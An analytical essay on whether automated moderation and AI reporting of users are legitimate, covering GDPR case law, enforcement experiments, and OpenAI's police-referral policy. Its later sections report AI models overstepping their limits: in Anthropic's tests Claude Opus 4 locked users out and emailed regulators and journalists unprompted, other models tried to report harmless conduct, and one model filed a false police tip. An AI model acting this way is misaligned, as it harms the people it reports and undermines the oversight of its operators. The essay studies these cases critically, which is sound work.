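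Consistency doesn't entitle an institution to enforce a norm, and a model can consistently misread a minority's dialect. People may also see automated proceedings as less fair, whatever their quality. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found this in two experiments comparing human and AI judges, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). The gap in perceived fairness narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. These are opinions about hypothetical courts, but they suggest that much of the resistance is to features that designers can change.

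### What a suspended tenant can contest

The reason that an operator gives for a suspension determines which arguments can overturn it. Suppose a tenant has accused a neighbour of stealing parcels:

| Reason the company gives | What the tenant can dispute |
|---|---|
| "Your comment scored 0.93." | Whether the software worked properly |
| "Most members would find your comment offensive." | Whether they really would |
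| "You accused a neighbour of theft without evidence, which rule 4 prohibits." | Whether she meant that neighbour, whether she had evidence, and whether rule 4 covers the comment |
| "The members' committee adopted rule 4 in March." | Whether the committee had the power to adopt it, and whether it should repeal it |

A suspended tenant who is told only that other members would disapprove of what she did can't usefully argue that she was right. Her photographs of the neighbour taking the parcels would help only if they changed the other members' reactions. She could ask 50 members whether they object, and if most didn't, that would be good evidence against the prediction, but few suspended people can run a survey. If the members do object, she loses the appeal, even if they object out of loyalty to a neighbour who is popular.

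An operator could reply that the members' reaction is sometimes what matters, as when they hear a word as a slur. The company can then give that as its reason, and the tenant can answer that she was quoting someone or that the word means something else in her dialect. Both answers depend on there being a rule with a purpose, which a reviewer can check her comment against.

The reviewer also has to be willing to disagree with the model. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which people followed a computer's recommendation even when they suspected it was malfunctioning. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefits systems that cut people's payments without explanation and kept no record that would let anyone work out the reason. A forum could save the comment, the version of the rule and the model's output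 each time it acts. It could also have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the model's output.

### When a score counts as a decision

Companies can make a decision hard to contest by having one calculate a score and another act on it. For example, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

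Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

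The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. They held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA.

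The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a company that sells scores to forums. Suppose a vendor rates each tenant's conduct and a manager suspends nearly everyone whose rating is low. The vendor would struggle to argue that it only supplies information. In an opinion reported in DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner reached a similar conclusion about AI systems that prepare decisions for people. The reasoning may not extend to the forum, though. A court would have to find that losing access to the forum affects a tenant about as seriously as being refused a loan, and a vendor that scores anonymous comments is less like SCHUFA than one that rates named people.

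Article 22 has another restriction that matters for moral judgments. Even a permitted automated decision may not be based on data about someone's political opinions, religious beliefs or sex life, among other things, without her explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. Forum comments often reveal such information.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would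 expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a wider package (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The governments of the member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that negotiations over the final text come next, so the existing Article 22 still applied then. The United Kingdom has already gone further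 with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions if people can learn of them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Authorising an institution to enforce a rule doesn't settle who decides what the rule means in software. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and three colleagues tested this with a seemingly simple rule, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed during an hour's commute and gave the data, with the speed limits along the route, to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets.

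Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) identifies the programmers as third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law", which, according to Robohub, the experiment contrasted with the law's intent. Other students received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

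Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues, who include all four researchers, give the highest total as more than 500 tickets for the single trip. A driver on that route would normally pass at most two police cars.

Every programmer had the same numbers, so the ticket counts differed because of questions that the speed limit leaves open. Suppose a senser takes one reading a second and the car is over the limit for 500 seconds, spread over 12 stretches of road. A program that treats each reading as an offence will issue 500 tickets, and one that treats each continuous stretch as an offence will issue 12. If the car was never more than 4 miles per hour over, a program with a tolerance of 5 will issue none. Some of the real speeding wasn't deliberate, because the cruise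 control was set to the limit and hills pushed the car over it.

The programmers were students with no legal training, and a police force would presumably notice a program that fined someone 500 times in one morning. Less extreme choices are easier to miss. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found a similar problem in real European rules for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The rules were often unclear, so programmers were in effect deciding what was legal. The paper suggests writing such laws with mathematical precision, or even making the program the official law. That would at least put the choices to a vote in the legislature, though few legislators could read the mathematics or code.

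A rule against "abuse" leaves far more open to interpretation than a speed limit does. If the tenants authorise their committee to enforce such a rule and the committee buys a model to do it, the vendor's engineers will settle most of the doubtful cases. The committee can keep control by deciding a few hundred test cases itself, publishing them, and rejecting any model that gets too many wrong.

### Enforcing a rule every time

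Hartzog and colleagues argue that automated enforcement can be excessive even when it is correct. Legislators wrote most laws on the assumption that police would miss many violations and choose to ignore others. When software makes detection nearly effortless, the same law becomes much harsher even though no one voted to change it.

Opponents of complete enforcement give three main reasons for their view. Officials need room for mercy because no rule anticipates every case, such as that of a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital. People sometimes need to disobey unjust laws, as Martin Luther King and Mahatma Gandhi did. And a society may need some lawbreaking to discover that a law is bad. American police rarely enforced the bans on private gay sex that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lawrence v. Texas*. If every violation had led to an arrest, gay couples could hardly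 have lived openly enough to change their neighbours' minds.

The argument from disobedience is strongest against systems that prevent an act altogether. King thought that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, which they can do even if the police catch everyone. But if a forum hides a protest post before anyone sees it, the post can't move other members. They can at least see what the author was punished for if the forum penalises her but leaves the post up.

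Incomplete enforcement also harms people, because officials choose whom to spare. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote that nothing opens the door to arbitrary action so effectively as letting officials apply a law to only a few people, since they then escape the political retribution they would face if they applied it to many. Ulysses S. Grant made a related point in his 1869 inaugural address, saying that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. On this view, bad rules survive because officials are lenient towards the well connected. If the forum's rule against swearing were enforced against the committee chair as often as against the teenagers, the committee would probably reconsider it.

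Grant's argument works only if the people whom the rule burdens have enough influence to change it. Strictly enforcing a law against a small, despised group may just harm the group. Still, Hartzog and colleagues concede that automation can reduce biased enforcement, and ignoring dangerous violations also does harm. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites evidence that fixed cameras can cut crashes causing death or injury on main urban roads by 47%. Preventing those crashes matters much more than a driver's interest in getting away with speeding.

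Automatic enforcement can also be unequal. Powers (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argues that American cities use traffic cameras to fill gaps in their budgets and that Black communities bear much of the burden. Rodney Perry, a Chicago businessman, got 11 tickets within a year, many for slightly exceeding the limit. Even if each camera treats every passing car alike, enforcement is unequal if officials put more cameras in some neighbourhoods than in others. A fixed fine also takes a larger share of a poor driver's income.

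Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human involvement or inefficiency at another. If cameras detect violations, for example, people should review the evidence. This leaves room for mercy, but also lets officials favour their friends. An operator could avoid some of this favouritism by writing leniency into the rule. The tenants' forum could give everyone two warnings a year, publish the excuses it accepts, and check only a random tenth of comments. Most minor violations would then go unpunished without the committee choosing which ones.

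### When many institutions use the same system

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary automated decision often wrongs nobody. An employer that rejects a good applicant because of a quirk in its software may be making a foolish choice, but the applicant can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman worry about many institutions using the same system, because the same quirk can then shut the applicant out everywhere.

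Suppose ten landlords each use software to screen applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of good tenants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good tenant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same software, one in ten good tenants is rejected by all ten landlords and has nowhere to live, while the rest get no wrongful rejections. A good tenant who applies to all ten gets one wrongful rejection on average in either case. Real systems fall between these two cases, since different vendors often train on similar data.

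An accuracy score for each landlord wouldn't reveal the difference. Neither would a consistency test, because the shared system treats the applicant the same way every time. Whoever controls such a system also has unusual power. Lazar, citing Creel and Hellman, observes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, which previously required going through legislatures and courts.

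Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up the pattern, for instance by introducing some randomness so that different institutions make different mistakes, rather than trying to make every decision rational. Two people with identical records may then get different answers, which was the objection raised in the case for consistency. That inconsistency seems acceptable when several models are about equally good and disagree about a borderline applicant. Randomness makes less sense when a landlord has solid evidence that an applicant threatened previous neighbours. With a shared system, though, a single successful appeal can correct the error everywhere, if the vendor passes the correction on.

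The same problem would arise if the company behind the tenants' forum sold its list of suspended people to other estates. A suspension that was a reasonable response to a quarrel in one building could follow a tenant for years. The tenants' committee may have the authority to exclude her from its own forum, but it has no authority over other estates.

### Standards that people negotiate

Some researchers want AI systems to follow standards that the affected people have agreed on, or could accept, instead of predictions of what most people approve of. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should align a system with standards that suit its social role, not with the combined preferences of its users or of humanity. They want everyone with a stake in that role to negotiate the standards. A forum moderator's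 standards would then differ from a friend's or a judge's.

Real negotiation is too slow to settle every comment. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues suggest that a system should approximate the agreements people would reach, with as much effort as the case deserves. It could apply a familiar rule to a routine case, and in an unusual or serious one it could simulate how the affected people might bargain. The proposal is based on contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what people would agree to, or couldn't reasonably reject, under suitable conditions.

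These proposals can give different results from predicted approval. Suppose 70% of the tenants would object to posts in Polish, and 10% speak little English. A system that enforces predicted disapproval will remove the Polish posts. In a negotiation, the Polish speakers could point out that they would lose their only way of asking neighbours for help, while the others lose a few seconds scrolling. Someone might suggest automatic translation, which nearly everyone could accept. A survey about whether Polish posts are acceptable would not have produced that idea, because respondents would only have been asked to judge the posts.

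Simulated bargaining brings back many of the problems of prediction. The developer chooses who takes part, what each of them wants and how strongly, and a model can misjudge all three. A simulated agreement also lacks the authority of a real one. Dworkin wrote of the imaginary contracts in political philosophy that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Even if you would have agreed yesterday to sell your bicycle for £100, that doesn't entitle anyone to take it today and leave you the money. A simulation may still be good evidence that a rule is fair, and so support the Wrongness or Coercion premise, but it does little to support the Authority premise.

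Actual negotiations also have faults. The landlord can afford lawyers and the tenants may fear eviction, so the tenants may accept a rule they resent. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, observe that people who adapt to a community's requirements don't necessarily endorse them, so an operator can't assume that members who obey a rule accept it. If every tenant has a veto, one person can block any rule against threats on the forum, but if nobody has one, the majority can outvote the Polish speakers. Newcomers are bound by terms they didn't help negotiate. A workable process needs a voting rule, some protections that no vote can remove, and regular chances to reopen the terms.

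Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, suggest a useful test for the people who run such a process. They distinguish a valid model, which is technically sound and useful to the client, from a legitimate one. In their example, the RAND Corporation's advice to New York on where to put its fire stations succeeded technically but provoked political and trade union opposition that greatly weakened its effect. They hold that advice is legitimate only if its justification convinces the people the adviser is dealing with and the adviser actively seeks as many different counterarguments as possible.

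The company could meet much of this test at little expense. Before switching on the model, it could publish the rule and 100 sample decisions, pay a tenants' adviser to look for bad ones, and invite objections from the people whose comments the model flags most often. It would also have to let the tenants reject the system. If the landlord can overrule them whenever the result is inconvenient, the tenants have only been consulted and have not authorised the system.

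## AI assistants that report or block people

People tell general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude much more in private than tenants post on a moderated forum, including what they have done wrong and whom they would like to hurt. The developer can scan these conversations and act on them. An assistant with email access can also contact someone itself before any person has looked at the evidence.

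### Refusing, ending a chat, closing an account and telling someone

Suppose the company that manages the estate gives tenants an AI assistant for booking repairs. A tenant asks it to help her claim for a carpet damaged by a leaking pipe, and mentions that she really ruined the carpet with bleach. The assistant, or the company behind it, could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What she could lose | What would justify it |
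|---|---|---|
| Refuse to write the claim | Help with one letter | A fair chance that helping would harm someone |
| End the conversation | The rest of that chat, though she can start another | Repeated attempts to get round the refusal |
| Close her account | Her records and her way of booking repairs | A finding that she broke a published rule, with a chance to appeal |
| Tell the landlord | Her privacy and perhaps her home | Good evidence of a serious harm that the landlord could prevent |

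A refusal restrains only the assistant, so it needs little justification, and the company can set a low threshold for it. Closing a user's account is a penalty, which requires a finding that the user broke a rule and the standing to enforce that rule.

Reporting a tenant to someone else needs the most justification, because the company then loses control over what happens to her. Once her landlord has read a report, the company can't take it back the way it could reopen a banned account. She may also never learn why he stopped renewing her lease, whereas she would notice a ban the next time she tried to book a repair. The company wouldn't need special authority to call the police, since anyone may report a crime. But it would need a good reason to reveal something she had told the assistant in private, and a false claim for a carpet probably isn't one.

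### Whether a model would report a friend

Language models usually choose to report a crime when researchers ask them to decide. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) gave six models short scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. Each crime had four levels of severity. Assaults ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones, and frauds from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness.

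The researchers asked three questions about these scenarios: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?", each followed by "in that situation". They used 27 versions of the prompt for every combination of question, severity and closeness, for a total of 1,296 prompts (3 × 4 × 4 × 27).

For each question, a model had 16 reporting rates, one for each combination of the crime's severity and the offender's closeness to the witness. When models were asked whether reporting is right, the median of these rates was above 0.9 for every model. When they were asked whether people report, the rates averaged only about 0.5 and varied far more, rising with severity and falling with closeness. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who is burgling a home, but that people don't, because of loyalty. The models' answers about what they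 would do themselves averaged above 0.9, much like their answers about what is right.

This is partly reassuring, because the models' judgments about what they should do didn't simply follow their predictions of what people do. Even if many people would keep quiet about a brother's burglary, that doesn't make it right. But the result also suggests that the models give loyalty less weight than people do. An assistant that reported nearly every offence it came across would be harsher than most witnesses, and few people would want to live with one.

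The evidence about people is limited, however. The study's only human data came from four members of the research team, who judged whether the cases in 80 scenarios should be reported, not whether people would report them. All four agreed on 61% of the scenarios. The claim that models are less loyal than people therefore rests mainly on the models' own predictions, although earlier research also found that human witnesses report less when they are close to the offender.

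It isn't obvious that a model should be as loyal as a friend, since the burglar's best friend owes him something that software doesn't. Confidentiality is a closer parallel for an assistant, because users tell it things they wouldn't tell the police. The study didn't test whether a model would report a user who had confided in it.

The models also only stated their choices and did not have to act on them. They had to answer yes or no, whereas a real witness could first talk to the friend or ask the victim what she wanted. The pattern also depends on training. One version of OLMo, an open model tested separately, answered that reporting was right in 84% of cases, that people report in 11%, and that it would report in 53%.

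### Claude Opus 4's emails to regulators

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on how it tested the model, describes the model acting on its judgment that users were doing wrong. In the test scenarios, users were doing something egregiously wrong and the model could run commands on a computer. When its instructions also included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat milder behavior.

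In one test, the model managed information for a simulated drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Its instructions told it to follow its conscience even if this conflicted with routine procedures. When a simulated user asked a loosely related question, the model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a federal inspector general before the user could intervene. It copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and ProPublica, a news organisation.

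The company and its documents were fictional. If the evidence had been real, patients' lives might have depended on someone sending that email, and many people would admire an employee who did. An assistant in real use could also be misled by a training exercise, a draft or files that a rival had planted. An employee could ask a colleague about the figures or check the original records before going to a regulator.

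Sending the copy to ProPublica needed a stronger justification than writing to the Food and Drug Administration. The regulator can demand the trial records and has to follow a procedure before it penalises anyone. A news organisation cannot demand the records to check the claim, and a story based on a mistake could do the company lasting damage.

Anthropic said this kind of intervention is "perhaps appropriate in principle" but could misfire when the model has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. It also used a classifier to search 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. The classifier found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. Not all of these were reports to outsiders, and many of the conversations were designed to provoke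 bad behavior, so the figures don't measure how often models would report people in ordinary use. VentureBeat reported that the disclosure still caused a backlash.

Researchers have since found similar behavior in newer models from several developers. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues report that how often it occurs varies widely between model families. Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when told to act morally. They were less likely to do so when given a more complex task, or when given more tools and a detailed workflow, which offered them other things to do. An operator who adds a sentence about integrity to make an assistant more honest can therefore accidentally make it more likely to report people.

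Some models also tried to report things that weren't wrong. When Anthropic released Petri, its automated testing tool, in October 2025, it described models that tried to blow the whistle on companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to reduce harm. This is a serious failure for an informant, because an innocent company with secretive memos may resemble a story's villain more than a guilty company with tidy records does.

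Anthropic's position is now more restrictive. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. It accepts that such reports could be right in principle, but it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. It also says that mistakes could do great harm and that society has no established way of handling reports from an AI system. Better models would address only the first of these concerns.

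### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

People who argue for more reporting most often cite a case in which a company did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and people had then reviewed it. The reviewers decided that it broke OpenAI's usage rules, but found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account and reported it to the police.

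O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the first account to the police if it found the account today. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not referring it, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. What happened inside the company is still in dispute. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled its safety team's recommendation to contact the police.

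In this case, the software found the account as intended, and people then had to decide whether the chats justified a report. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have changed the outcome if they had applied the same standard. The ban was also a weak substitute for a report, because it warned nobody who could have intervened and didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

It is much harder to know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already answered several calls about the attacker's mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns from the home, which they later returned to the lawful owner. According to a US criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the two discussed preparations for the shooting from November 2025, five months after the ban. Officers who visited in June might therefore have found no plan to stop. But a record of the chats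 might have made them more reluctant to return guns to the household, or quicker to act on a later warning. The case is good evidence that not reporting can be a terrible mistake, but it can't show how often a report would help.

### What OpenAI now reports to the police

Many users first learned in August 2025 that OpenAI might report them. The company mentioned it partway through a long blog post about mental health. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction.

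OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the procedure in more detail:

1. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts that may involve violence or break other rules.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, including any pattern over time.
3. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, and the user can appeal.
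4. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, a further investigation assesses the risk, with advice from mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to meet the last condition. OpenAI dropped that requirement after finding that someone might be dangerous without discussing all three with a chatbot.

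In OpenAI's procedure, people make the decision, unlike with Claude Opus 4's emails. The procedure also doesn't depend on predicting moral judgments, since users are referred only if someone is in danger. A user can write something that nearly everyone would find disgusting without giving OpenAI a reason to call the police. The company instead has to predict violence, which is rare and hard to foresee.

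The reviewers may not have enough time to do this well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. The April policy mentions appeals against enforcement decisions such as bans, but it doesn't mention a way to contest a referral.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of this figure, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that there was no baseline for comparison. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing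 how many of the people referred were dangerous.

Reports about child exploitation are far more common. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 of them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. These reports usually need less guesswork, because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, and possessing it is itself a crime. A reviewer can often identify such material from the file, whereas a violent fantasy in a chat may never lead to anything.

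In October 2026, OpenAI also announced plans for ChatGPT to end conversations in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. This is less severe than a ban and doesn't involve the police. But it could cut off a person who was being talked out of violence, so it matters whether ChatGPT only refuses to continue or also tells the person how to reach someone who can help.

Canadian politicians have asked for a legal duty to report users to the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for federal rules on when AI companies must do so, The Logic reported. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues against lowering the standard for reporting. He writes that users could face police investigations over harmless conversations, and that the same duty might spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would require companies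 to publish their criteria for reporting and how many reports they make each year. If those criteria prove too strict, he would have the government develop uniform standards.

Geist is right that the public can't judge a policy it hasn't seen. Publishing the criteria wouldn't by itself have led anyone to report the Tumbler Ridge account, but it would have let people object to them before the shooting. A count of referrals would be more useful if companies also published how many led the police to a real threat, to the extent that the police could tell them.

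### Weighing a false report against silence

Mass shootings are so harmful that even a small chance of preventing one can justify a report. The threshold rule can show how small if it includes the possibility that a report won't help. Let *s* be the probability that a user is planning an attack, *a* the harm of reporting an innocent person, *b* the harm of an attack, and *q* the probability that a report would prevent it. Reporting does less expected harm than silence when

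*s* > *a* / (*a* + *q* × *b*).

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false report, and a report would prevent one attack in ten, the threshold for reporting someone is a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, that they will attack. A company following this rule would report everyone at that level of risk and be wrong about 99 people in every 100.

But many people may reach the threshold. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its system flags 99% of them and one in 10,000 of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 people, of whom 99, or about 1%, are dangerous. That percentage is almost exactly the threshold. Police who received 10,000 reports couldn't investigate each one well, so each additional weak report would make the strong ones less useful. If the chance that reporting an attacker prevents the attack fell from one in ten to one in 100, the threshold would rise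 to about 9%, and reporting all those people would do more harm than good.

The harm of a false report also varies a great deal, from a polite phone call to armed officers at the door of someone who may be in a mental health crisis. Some of the harm falls on people who are never reported. If users expect the police to read their chats, a man frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop talking about them, and the company will lose its chance to direct him to help. The formula leaves out this harm to unreported people because it treats each report separately.

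A company may be slow to discover its model's mistakes. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. This was an accident during testing and involved no moral judgment. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so it apparently harmed no innocent person. But it took two months for the mistake to be detected and reported to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". If a more convincing tip had accused someone, she could not have corrected it during that time because she wouldn't have known it existed.

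These harms are a reason to keep the standard for police reports high, and to have people make the decision and record why they made it, but they don't justify ignoring everyone below that standard. OpenAI's April policy includes some responses short of calling the police, such as directing users to local crisis services. OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if they seem to need support. Messaging that contact needs much less justification than calling the police, because the user agreed to it in advance and chose the recipient. It does little about someone who is determined to hide a plan, so the company still has to decide whether the evidence about that person is strong enough to call the police.
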